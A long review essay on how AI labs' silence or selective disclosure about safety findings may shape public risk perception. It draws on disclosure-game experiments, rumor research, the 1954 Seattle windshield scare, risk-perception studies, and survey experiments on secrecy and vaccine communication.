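Feedback helped. In the last 15 rounds of the version with feedback, the average guess after a silence was 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. Players in fixed roles without feedback still guessed too high by about 0.6. People can learn to be skeptical of silence, but these players needed a few dozen rounds, and they learned what the sender had hidden immediately after each one.

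In the revised study, telling receivers how often senders disclosed each number did not significantly improve their guesses, although Jin and colleagues had reported on VoxEU that it did in an earlier version. After players saw these figures, the average guess rose from 2.13 to 2.17 among those who had played without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 among those who had played with it. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were in the wrong direction. Transparency indexes give the public much weaker information, since they count what companies publish but don't show what the silent ones have found, so they are unlikely to make readers properly skeptical.

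Applied to AI labs, the experiment's results imply that silence lowers perceived risk as long as feedback is rare, which it usually is. Most people never learn what a lab withheld, or learn it long afterwards. Jin and colleagues suggest that voluntary disclosure may work for the crunchiness of cereal, which buyers discover when they eat it, but not for the fat content of salad dressing. The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to learn from experience, because nobody can tell whether a lab that avoids a catastrophe was careful or lucky, and a catastrophe would reveal the risk too late to prevent it.

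Officials who receive confidential incident reports get more feedback than the public, so they are more likely to learn how much a particular lab leaves out. This won't necessarily worry them more, since they might also learn that most of what it leaves out is routine. People who have learned to distrust car makers' silence may have to learn again with AI labs. In an experiment by Li and Schipper that Jin and colleagues cite, players had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of numbers to another.

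### Films, restaurants and earnings forecasts

Evidence from real markets mostly agrees with the laboratory result. Film studios sometimes use a "cold opening", keeping a film from critics until its release. According to Jin and colleagues, a 2012 study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that studios do this with their weaker films and that audiences don't fully allow for it. Filmgoers get better feedback than almost anyone who thinks about AI, since they know within two hours whether a film was bad. But each cold opening involves a different film, and a disappointed viewer may blame the director without thinking about the missing reviews.

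Other businesses also disclose selectively. Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it, many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well, and many grocery products carried no nutritional information until it became mandatory. Posting a hygiene grade costs very little and customers can easily check it, so these cases meet the conditions for unraveling better than AI labs do, yet disclosure was still far from complete. These cases don't show that naive customers were the reason, because several things can stop a business from disclosing. Jin and colleagues make this point, and they designed their laboratory game to separate the possible causes.

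Companies may also disclose less if people read too little into their silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models this effect for the earnings forecasts that managers choose to give investors. If share prices don't fully reflect what a missing forecast implies, investors take silence for better news than it is, so managers feel less pressure to publish forecasts and publish fewer. By analogy, AI companies would say less about their safety work if the public underreacted to their silence.

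Companies sometimes publish bad news when they could have kept quiet, which the simplest models don't predict. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast poor earnings. Managers may want a reputation for candor, or fear that shareholders will sue if the news comes out late. OpenAI's disclosure of six safety incidents is consistent with both motives.

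If companies had a strong legal duty to report bad news, their silence would suggest that they had none to report, which is the reverse of the usual inference. American voters who wrongly assume that AI labs have such a duty in all cases will find silence reassuring when they shouldn't.

### Where the game differs from AI

Receivers in the game could not guess lower than 1. Since the true average behind a silence was about 1.7, they had far more room to guess too high than too low, and a player who guessed at random would have looked trusting. Jin and colleagues accounted for random guessing, but no player could suspect anything worse than a 1. With AI, outsiders don't know what the worst possible finding is. They can suspect a lab of hiding evidence of an imminent disaster when it is really hiding an embarrassing bug, a mistake that the game ruled out.

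The numbers also weren't frightening, and the receiver had no reason to hate an anonymous student at the next terminal. Even so, some receivers may have resented silence. When 26 of the New York players repeated an earlier guess that no longer affected a real sender's earnings, the average guess rose by 0.2. Jin and colleagues suggest that players had been guessing low partly to punish senders for keeping quiet, but with so few players the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many people already dislike AI companies, and if they punish silence by believing the worst, they could become more worried.

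In the experiment, everything the receivers knew about the number came from the sender. People who wonder about an AI company also hear from journalists, former employees and rival companies, and they may pass on rumors when the company says nothing. Some of these sources will exaggerate. But a leak can show people what a particular silence concealed, as feedback did in the experiment.

Other differences suggest that the game understates the dampening. A receiver couldn't miss the blank space on her screen, whereas most people don't notice what an AI lab leaves out and so never become skeptical. Senders also couldn't be vague. Jin and colleagues mention an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which senders with middling news sometimes used vague messages, and receivers failed to draw the right conclusions from them. A lab that answers a hard question with a vague reassurance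 may do better than one that says nothing.

Unraveling has occurred in some laboratory experiments. In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, bidders competed in auctions for items whose quality the seller could reveal or conceal, and the prices and quality of the concealed items both fell, as the theory predicts. Auctions may encourage unraveling because a bidder who is too trusting overpays and finds out. Investors in AI companies are in a somewhat similar position. Voters and legislators aren't, because misreading a company's silence about catastrophic risk usually has no consequences for them, at least for a long time.

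## Rumor research: how people fill a gap in official information

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a receiver who saw a blank screen had to guess alone, but outside the laboratory, people who wonder what a company is keeping quiet about ask each other. A rumor is an unverified claim, which may well be true, that people pass on to make sense of an unclear and important situation. *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007) explains that rumor differs from news because it spreads mainly outside formal media and official channels. If silence about safety work makes people more worried, rumor is a likely reason, because a rumor can describe a danger far worse than anything the company found.

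### Importance times ambiguity

Most research on rumor starts from a formula by the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman. They put it into words in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, a 1945 paper that Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, and into symbols in a book two years later:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it.

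Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, there is no rumor if either is zero. People don't spread rumors about an important matter when everyone knows the facts, or about an unclear one that nobody cares about. A moderate amount of both also produces more rumor than a lot of one and a little of the other. On an invented scale, an importance of 9 and an ambiguity of 1 give 9, while 5 and 5 give 25. An AI lab that withholds a test result may greatly increase ambiguity and still cause no rumors among people who have no interest in AI.

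The formula looks more exact than it is. Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's research, published in 1938, on what influences people's predictions, rather than deriving it from data on rumors. In the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani accepts that it includes the important variables but points out that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship between them.

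Allport and Postman got some of their best evidence almost by accident. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, rumors spread that the American fleet had been "wiped out" and that the government didn't dare admit it. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than officially reported, and 68 percent said they were greater or much greater. Three days later, President Roosevelt repeated the official figures in a broadcast. On February 25, Allport and Postman put the same question to a similar group. About two thirds of those who had missed the speech thought the losses were greater, compared with about 44 percent of those who had heard or read it.

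The students chose whether to follow the speech. Those who did may already have trusted Roosevelt more, so he may have changed fewer minds than the figures suggest. A student could also answer "greater" without having heard any rumor, by assuming that a government at war understates its losses. Even so, the students were in much the same position as people who think an AI lab is holding something back. Most of them imagined something worse than the official account, and nearly half of those who followed the speech remained unconvinced by the president's reassurance. Silence would amplify worry only if people imagined something worse than the truth, and the study doesn't show whether the students did.

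### From missing news to distrusted news

Shibutani, who had studied rumor among Japanese Americans in wartime internment camps, called rumor "improvised news". In his account, people want news most when a decision is pending and lose interest afterward. When official sources supply less news than people want, people pool what they know and settle on the most plausible explanation. Censorship therefore encourages rumor, and people who know about the censorship want unofficial news even more. By the same reasoning, a lab's refusal to release a test report should cause more talk in the week before a vote on an AI bill than a year later.

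But supplying more official news doesn't always help. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier and been replaced by a lookalike, even though information about him was plentiful. Donovan describes how debunking merely encouraged the claim of a cover-up, because believers distrusted the official channels. She argues that people who spread rumors often create much of the ambiguity themselves. If so, a full report from a lab that people already distrust could just give them more material to interpret.

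The psychologist Ralph Rosnow revised the formula to take people's state of mind into account. In his version, rumor depends on general uncertainty, how much the outcome matters to the person, anxiety, and credulity (how readily the person believes the rumor). A 1948 study by Leon Festinger and his colleagues, which Shibutani summarizes, provides some evidence that personal relevance matters. A rumor had spread through a housing project that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The parents of small children may also have talked to each other more, which would produce the same result.

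Studies disagree about whether anxiety makes people spread rumors. In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) had 24 students wait to retake an exam orally. Half watched a classmate fail it, while the other half reviewed easy sample questions. The students made anxious by watching the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. In *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, Pezzo and Beckstead studied rumors about a college student's sudden death from meningitis and about the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. They typically found that anxiety had no overall effect on whether people passed on a rumor, but that believing it had a strong effect. People who are frightened of AI may therefore not pass on a frightening story about a lab unless they also believe it.

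DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumor partly by what people use it for. People in a confusing situation first try to make sense of it alone. If that fails, they suggest explanations to each other and discuss them, which may also help them avoid a threat or prepare for bad news. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, one rumor held that the Allies had used a fine gasoline mist, and another held, correctly, that the energy came from splitting small particles.

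The explanations people come up with aren't always frightening. DiFonzo and Bordia give the example of General Motors, which announced that it would soon close a plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, but didn't explain why, when or how. Workers then passed on rumors that the plant would stay open to build another car, or that the Japanese would take it over. These rumors were more hopeful than the company's partial disclosure.

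Allport and Postman report an analysis of 1,000 wartime rumors collected across the United States in 1942, of which 66 percent expressed hostility toward some group and only 25 percent expressed fear. People said, for instance, that the Army was wasting whole sides of beef. If people respond to a lab's silence with stories about greed or incompetence, they will trust the lab less but may not think a catastrophe is any more likely.

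### Whether rumors become less accurate

Allport and Postman also studied what happens to a story as people repeat it. One person heard a description of a picture, with about twenty details, and repeated it to a second, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. Across 11 of these experiments, about 70 percent of the details had disappeared after five or six retellings. People also changed the story to fit their expectations. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments that used it, people were describing the Black man as holding the razor by the end.

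Short statements changed much less than long ones as people repeated them. People would probably drop most of the caveats from a lab's detailed account of a failed test, but they might repeat a one-line finding almost word for word.

Rumors in real life have sometimes stayed more accurate. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a girls' school. According to Shibutani, the principal had abruptly removed four students from their classroom, and the rumor linked them to missing examinations. When the matter was important to the girls, they spread the rumor far more and invented far more new ones, as the formula predicts. Schachter and Burdick found no sign that the planted rumor became distorted. An accurate leak about an AI lab could likewise stay accurate while people invent other stories around it.

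Rumors can even become more accurate, as Theodore Caplow found with many that circulated among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War. Shibutani explains that men in danger try to check what they hear and stop relying on people who have been wrong before. After comparing many cases, he concluded that rumors are reasonably accurate when excitement is mild, but when it is intense, people accept whatever fits the general mood. Rumors among AI researchers about a rival's test results may therefore be more accurate than those among a frightened public after a serious incident, especially if the researchers know people they can ask.

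Someone who hears a rumor can't always tell how uncertain it is. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* notes that people often pass on rumors as questions, but on social media many leave out the question mark. *Could This Be True?*, by Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, examined tweets about six rumors from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and a 2014 hostage siege in Sydney. Only 2 percent of tweets expressed any uncertainty about a Boston rumor that a man had been planning to propose to his girlfriend. The highest share was 43 percent, for a "false flag" rumor (a false flag is an attack staged so that someone else gets the blame).

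### The Seattle windshield scare of 1954

In the spring of 1954, car owners in Washington State noticed small pits in their windshields. The police suspected vandals, according to *What Pitted Seattle's Glass?* (Gardner, 2020). People had been reading about Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on March 1. It was far more powerful than scientists had expected, and it gave 23 Japanese fishermen severe radiation poisoning. The pits therefore mattered to anyone who suspected fallout, and nobody could say what had caused them. On April 14, The Oregon Statesman's *Windshield Cracking Spreads To 3rd County in Washington* (1954) reported at least 500 damaged cars and almost as many theories as damaged windshields.

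Officials helped spread the alarm. Police set up roadblocks around the town of Anacortes, and 75 marines searched every car at a naval air station on Whidbey Island. According to Slater's *What really happened in the case of the Great Seattle Windshield Mystery*, the local police chief blamed the bomb tests even though Geiger counters found nothing. The sheriff of King County, which includes Seattle, said that ordinary road use couldn't explain the damage. Residents had filed more than 3,000 reports by the end of April 15, the day after the first ones in Seattle. The mayor appealed to President Eisenhower for help. The Center for Inquiry (2000) lists the actions of politicians, police and the military, all of whom were involved here, among the things that can reinforce a collective delusion.

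The pits turned out to be normal wear. Gravel and other small objects had been hitting windshields for years, and older cars had more damage, but drivers had not looked closely at the glass before. Seattle's police laboratory attributed 5 percent of the reports to "hoodlum-ism" and 95 percent to "public hysteria", according to WOSU (2015), and new reports stopped abruptly by April 17.

Trusted officials may not have ended the scare. Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, in *Rumors Have Rules* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), attribute its end to high trust in the authorities who debunked it, if the accounts from the time are true. But Harley Bovee, the chemist who investigated the pits for the University of Washington, didn't release his results until June 10, almost eight weeks after the reports stopped.

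A survey also makes this explanation less convincing. On April 19 the sociologist Otto Larsen had students telephone 1,000 people chosen at random from the Seattle directory. Of the 964 who took part, half blamed an "unusual physical agent", and most of those meant the bomb tests. According to Gardner, Larsen thought the scare ended because people had been expecting some harm from the tests and felt relieved once it seemed to have happened. It may also have ended because most drivers had already inspected their windshields and had nothing new to report. Whatever the reason, the reports stopped while many people still believed the rumor. The rumor also outlasted the reports elsewhere. On April 23, Vile (1954) reported that people in Prince Rupert, British Columbia, were asking whether their rain was radioactive.

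The cause of the pits was harmless and nobody was hiding it, so an early, believable explanation would probably have made people less worried. Such an explanation might also reduce worry when an AI lab has kept quiet about a harmless finding, but the Seattle case is a poor guide to silence about an alarming one. The officials who ruled out ordinary wear before they knew the cause probably spread more fear than they would have by saying nothing.

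### Dread, trust and social amplification

Most drivers who suspected that something unusual had happened to their windshields blamed nuclear fallout. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic, offers one reason. It describes surveys in which people rated many hazards, and two groups of qualities stood out. The first, dread, applied to hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The second, unfamiliarity, applied to hazards that were new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Laypeople judged the hazards they dreaded to be riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly, whereas experts' judgments were closer to the expected number of deaths. An AI catastrophe would probably score high on both qualities, so people who have to guess what a lab is hiding may readily think of one.

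Slovic also argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. In his 1993 study, 103 students rated how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant, and the bad news generally had a larger effect than the good news. If people judge AI labs in the same way, a lab caught concealing something once could lose more trust than it had gained from years of publishing routine system cards.

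The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized Slovic's work on dread for relying on averages. Dread and unfamiliarity explain the average ratings of different hazards well, but they explain much less of why one person is more worried than another. Sjöberg also found that trust was only modestly related to perceived risk, so a lab could lose a lot of trust without making people much more afraid of AI. The good and bad events in the study of trust weren't necessarily equally important, and later research suggests that its result depends partly on what people already think of the technology.

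In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed a broader framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They treat news of a hazard as a signal that passes through scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaigners and ordinary conversations, and people can strengthen or weaken it at each point. The reaction may then lead to consequences such as lost sales or new regulation, including for other companies in the same industry. A lab that says nothing about an event lets others interpret it first, and a rumor about one lab could harm other labs too.

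Kasperson and his colleagues use "amplification" to mean a reaction out of proportion to the danger as experts assess it. This differs from comparing silence with disclosure, because people could be more worried than the experts and still less worried than they would be if a lab had published what it knew. Critics object that the framework assumes experts know the true size of a risk, which is especially doubtful for an AI catastrophe. The framework is also hard to disprove, because it can explain either a large or a small reaction after the fact.

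### What the theories predict about AI labs

Silence can cause rumors only if people notice it and find the situation more ambiguous as a result. A missing test report doesn't puzzle people who never knew about the test. The subject must also matter to those who notice, or the formula gives zero. If they trust the lab, they may accept its explanation that it can't publish a result for security reasons, but if they don't, they may wonder what the real reason is. In survey experiments, vague messages about vaccines have similarly encouraged conspiracy beliefs.

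These ideas imply that silence leads to rumors when people notice it, care about the subject and have little trust in the lab. Most silence about safety deliberations goes unnoticed, so rumors should be most common around conspicuous events, such as the OpenAI board's poorly explained dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Partial disclosure should be especially likely to cause rumors. In their joint statement about cryptography, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI told people that some of the protection they rely on was weak but didn't say which part.

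The prediction differs for policymakers, who are more likely than voters to notice and care that a report is missing. But those who can ask the lab or read a confidential incident report have less need to speculate. Legislators who follow AI closely but have no such access may be the most exposed to rumor. Most voters would hear a rumor only after journalists or people they know had picked it up.

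More rumors wouldn't necessarily mean that people see a greater risk of catastrophe. Silence would increase perceived risk in this way only if people believed a rumor about a catastrophe that was more alarming than what the lab could have told them. The hopeful rumors at General Motors and the hostile ones of 1942 show that silence alone doesn't determine what a rumor is about or whether it is hopeful or hostile.

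It would count against the prediction if a lab that fully disclosed an incident faced as many rumors as one that was conspicuously silent about a similar incident. It would also count against it if people who trusted a lab spread rumors about its silence as readily as people who didn't, or if people who cared little about AI spread as many as people who cared a lot. Researchers would have to measure how much people trusted the lab and cared about AI before the silence began, because otherwise they could explain any surge in rumors by deciding afterwards that the subject must have been important. If noticed silence reliably caused rumors but didn't change people's estimates of catastrophe, the account of rumor would still hold, but it would no longer support the claim that silence makes people more afraid of AI.

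## Survey experiments on secrecy and openness

People who spread rumors about a secretive organization may have distrusted it all along, so it is hard to tell how its silence affected them. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving each participant one of several versions of a short text at random. One version might say that a government negotiated in secret, and another that it negotiated in the open. With enough participants, the groups differ on average only in what they read, so any sizable difference in their answers must come from the text.

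The experiments on secrecy and openness concern governments and health authorities rather than AI labs. The participants were members of the public, sometimes students. Most of the researchers asked whether people approved of a decision, believed a document or trusted an authority, and only a few asked how much danger people thought there was.

### Trade talks behind closed doors

In 2015 and 2016, many Europeans protested against the European Union's planned trade agreements with the United States and Canada. One of their complaints was that the talks were secret. Even elected representatives could read many of the documents only in a secure room in Brussels. But the protesters also worried about food safety and labor standards, so the protests alone don't show whether secrecy reduced support for the agreements.

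*Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* reports an experiment on this question with 2,575 members of a representative German panel, in July 2017. Participants read about a fictional agreement between the EU and Australia, including one likely benefit and one possible drawback. The agreement concerned trade for half of them and the environment for the other half. Within each half, a third read nothing about how the talks had gone, a third read that all proposals had gone online immediately, and a third read that the public had no access until the talks were over, when the results went online. Participants then rated the agreement from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good). The table gives the estimated share who rated it 4 or higher.

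| What participants read about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| Open throughout | 56% | 76% |
| Secret until finished | 36% | 57% |

Support for both agreements was about 20 percentage points lower when the talks were secret than when they were open. Compared with no information about the talks, secrecy lowered support for the trade agreement by 9 points and for the environmental agreement by 20. Across the whole sample, the estimated average effect was a drop of almost 16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 20.

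The people who read nothing about the talks resemble an audience that hasn't noticed a company's silence. They liked the environmental agreement as much as people who knew the talks had been open, and support fell only when people were told the talks had been secret. For the trade agreement, support was higher when people knew the talks had been open, so a negotiator who said nothing about the process would have missed that extra support. The researchers think openness couldn't help the environmental agreement much because it was already popular.

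Secrecy lowered scores on the six-point scale by 0.36 points among people who said they personally gained from globalization and by 0.44 among those who didn't. The researchers conclude that the effect was much the same across groups, but their figures differ more by education. Secrecy lowered scores by 0.27 points among people without vocational or university qualifications and by 0.58 among those who had them. If education has the same effect on reactions to AI labs, policymakers may resent a lab's secrecy more than the average voter does. The researchers also note that the European Parliament rejected an anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012, and that the secrecy of the negotiations was one of the main reasons.

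The researchers suggest that when talks are closed, journalists and legislators can't object to a bad clause in time, so people expect less from the result. This explanation could apply to AI. They also suggest that secrecy may lead people to imagine unrealistic worst cases. But participants only rated the agreement, so the experiment can't show that anyone imagined such cases or felt anxious. The participants also knew the main consequences of the deal they were judging, whereas someone who hears that a lab is withholding a test report has to guess what is in it.

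### Covert operations and the value of success

Americans in a second set of experiments also disliked secrecy, but cared much more about results. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three experiments from November 2018, each with about 1,000 US adults. Participants read about two invented crises abroad. In one, the US government decided to help rebels overthrow a dictator who tortured his people. The government told the American public about its operation in one of the two crises and kept it completely secret in the other. Participants rated their approval of each operation from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether it had succeeded.

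| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterward | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret or public operation | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Same, but some learned that most Americans opposed it | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Same as 1, but secrecy gave no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

In the first experiment, participants rated an open operation about 4.2 and a secret one about 3.6 before they knew the outcome. Once they knew it, most of that gap disappeared, and success affected ratings several times as much as secrecy. Participants might have paid too much attention to the outcome because it came last, so Myrick repeated the experiment with another 1,000 adults who read everything at once and gave a single rating. Secrecy had an even smaller effect in the repeat experiment.

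The penalty was largest in the third experiment, where participants read that military experts agreed secrecy wouldn't affect the outcome, so it was hard to see any reason for hiding the operation except to keep Americans from knowing about it. In the second experiment, public opposition lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but there was no clear sign that it made secrecy less acceptable. Myrick had also expected people to object more to secret military force than to secret shipments of money and weapons, but they didn't.

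The most important outcome of a lab's decision to release an AI model, whether it leads to catastrophe, isn't known. The larger, earlier penalty is therefore probably the better guide to how people would judge the lab. People might still treat a popular, useful product as a success and forgive the secrecy behind it. Either way, participants rated a decision, so the results don't measure perceived risk.

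The reason for secrecy also affects how people judge it. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, asked US adults about secret talks on security and economic agreements and randomly varied the government's justification. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

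AI labs can have both security and reputational reasons for secrecy. People would probably tolerate a lab that withholds a method for breaking cryptography more readily than one that withholds a test result to avoid bad press. But a lab protecting its reputation can always claim to be protecting security. Myrick gave participants a justification from the government, while an AI lab's audience would have to decide whether to believe the lab's justification.

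### The secrecy heuristic

Secrecy can also make people take information more seriously. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) used three experiments on US foreign policy to show that people tend to judge information as better because it is, or was, secret. The same researchers applied the idea to the debate over government surveillance in a New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

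The sample sizes and averages for the first two experiments appear in *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article that a user reposted on a political forum. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online acted as State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each politician. Some participants read that the unfavorable fact had been classified and the favorable one was public, and others read the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavorable fact was secret and 3.01 when the favorable fact was secret.

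That gap of 0.48 is between two opposite situations. No group read two public facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much keeping one fact secret changes people's responses.

In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about Belarus's sale of military aircraft to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, which advises the president. One of the two was stamped as formerly secret. The students rated each paper's quality from 1 to 11. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports overall averages of 7.46 for secret papers and 6.93 for public ones.

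The secrecy label may have helped only one of the papers. *how secrecy can distort data* reports that the National Security Council's paper scored an average of 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. If the two groups of students were about the same size, the overall averages imply that the State Department's paper scored roughly 6.9 or 7 either way. Perhaps students expected the Council to have better secrets. With 56 people, the difference could also be due to chance.

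The third experiment used a single 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier 2013), the researchers told some participants that the memo had been secret until recently and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the Council had acted more wisely in using it. Richey reports that people who rated the information highly also tended to rate the decisions highly, with a correlation of 0.41.

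It may be reasonable to trust a document more because it was secret. Dick Heuer, in a comment on Richey's post, asked what evidence showed that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper story on the same event. Nicholas Bohm, commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that governments keep the minutes of high-level meetings secret so that people will speak frankly. If that works, a reader has good reason to think a once-secret document is franker than one written for the public. The experiments used the same wording for secret and public documents, but a reader still has to judge how honest the writer was, and secrecy is some evidence about that.

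An AI lab's system card is written for publication, whereas staff write an internal memo for each other. If the memo leaks, people may believe it more than they would have believed the same warning in the system card. Silence could then amplify worry, though only after it ended. If the leaked memo says that the tests went well, the same tendency should make it more reassuring than a press release. (A clever company could exploit this by leaking good news, and people who suspected it would probably stop giving leaks extra credit.)

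Another reader of Schneier's post, who had seen the full paper, noted that the researchers chose obscure topics because people already have opinions about familiar ones. A leaked memo might therefore sway someone who has hardly thought about AI more than it would sway a legislator who has spent two years on an AI bill. Richey thinks the heuristic probably affects decision-makers too, but none of the three experiments included any.

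### Hints from unnamed officials

Governments often reveal part of a secret through anonymous officials. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two nationally representative survey experiments on this practice. Messages from anonymous officials raised support for a government's covert action more than messages from named officials did. The effect didn't depend on the politics of the source or the audience. The proposed explanation is that people took the anonymous message as a sign that the action had succeeded.

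This fits Myrick's finding about success, because if people care mainly about whether an operation worked, a hint that it did should win their support even if they can't check it. It also fits the secrecy heuristic, since an official who talks without permission appears to be passing on genuine information.

An unnamed employee who tells a reporter how a lab's tests went might have a similar effect, making people more likely to believe the claim whether the results were said to be good or bad. Nobody has shown which kind of claim would be more common. The experiments concern military action, where people naturally infer success from a confident official. With AI safety, people may instead think that a source who insists on anonymity fears punishment for telling the truth.

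*Denying the obvious* describes three experiments in which Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. All participants saw evidence of who was responsible, but some read that the country had claimed responsibility and others that it had denied it. The denial reduced people's desire to escalate, partly because it left some uncertainty and partly because it seemed less insulting. A lab that doesn't admit to an incident might likewise face weaker demands for punishment, even if outsiders have good evidence against it. But Americans may want an excuse to avoid a war with Iran, and they have no similar reason to be lenient with an AI company.

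### Why the results point in different directions

In the German experiment and Myrick's, a government kept secrets from the public. Participants could feel shut out and suspect that officials had avoided scrutiny because they were doing something wrong. In the secrecy-heuristic experiments, participants read the secret themselves, so they had no reason to feel excluded, and the stamp suggested that somebody had once thought the document worth protecting.

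The questions also differed. When people are asked whether they approve of a decision, they think about how officials made it and whether it worked, but they judge a document's accuracy by looking for clues to its quality. The same person may therefore disapprove of an AI lab for hiding a memo and still believe the memo when it leaks.

That combination would be bad for the lab if the memo were alarming, but most silence doesn't end in a leak. While the memo stays hidden, people have no document to rate, so the experiments on secret documents have little bearing on their beliefs. The lab's audience is then more like the Germans who learned that the talks had been secret, though they also learned what the talks had produced.

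Travers and colleagues' third experiment fits this explanation less well, because people approved more of the National Security Council's decisions when they were based on secret information. In that experiment the evidence behind the decision was secret, whereas in Myrick's experiments the government concealed the action itself. People may accept that an AI lab relies on confidential test results but still object if it conceals that it overruled its own staff.

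### Open and vague messages about vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how much to say about the drawbacks of new vaccines. Some researchers called for radical transparency, even if it led fewer people to get vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of such openness in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. The study had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

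Petersen and colleagues compared messages that openly described a vaccine's good features, openly described its bad features, or offered vague reassurance. Openly describing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to accept it, and it reduced their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

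Willingness to take a vaccine differs from perceived risk, but people who read about a vaccine's bad features probably saw it as riskier. If so, openness can raise both perceived risk and trust at the same time, as OpenAI's disclosure of its six incidents may have done.

Vague reassurance reduced trust in the authorities without increasing acceptance, which counts against the hope that saying little will keep people calm. It also increased belief in conspiracy theories, as rumor research would predict. Vague reassurance from an AI lab may work somewhat better or worse than from a health authority, because it concerns a danger that most people have never looked into, and because polls find that many people already have little trust in AI companies.

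People who distrust an authority sometimes blame its silence, though they may not know their own reasons. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that the way scientists and politicians had communicated made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 61 percent felt that key information had been missing and about 91 percent found the communication hard to understand. Respondents were not randomly assigned to receive different messages, and those who disliked vaccines for other reasons may have found it easy to blame the communication. Still, difficulty understanding was the more common complaint, so a very long system card might satisfy auditors and leave other readers feeling uninformed.

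### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Reassurance that is precise rather than vague risks being contradicted by events. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this with 328 adults in the United Kingdom in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60 percent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40 percent effective.

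At first, the two announcements worked equally well. The researchers had expected people to prefer the confident one, but both groups trusted the representative to the same degree and were equally willing to get vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, and it fell further among those who had heard the confident version. The difference between the groups was then d = 0.34. This is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' answers vary:

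d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The effect on trust is modest but fairly clear. With a d of 0.34, a randomly chosen person who heard the uncertain announcement would trust the representative more than a randomly chosen person who heard the confident one about 60 percent of the time. Willingness to get vaccinated also fell more after the confident announcement, but the remaining gap between the groups was only 0.20 and not quite statistically significant.

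The cautious representative was wrong too, because 40 percent lies outside the range of 50 to 70. People seem to have given her credit for admitting that she might not know everything. An AI lab that says its safeguards prevent a certain kind of misbehavior could expect to lose more trust after an incident than one that had admitted gaps. The experiment gives little reason to think the confident claim would have benefited the lab before the incident.

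People who lose trust in a speaker don't always change their minds about the subject. Batteux and colleagues mention research in which investors lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and got a forecast wrong, but kept their money in the investment. In the vaccine experiment, however, people lost confidence in both the representative and the vaccine. People who learn that a lab falsely reassured them may or may not also become more afraid of AI.

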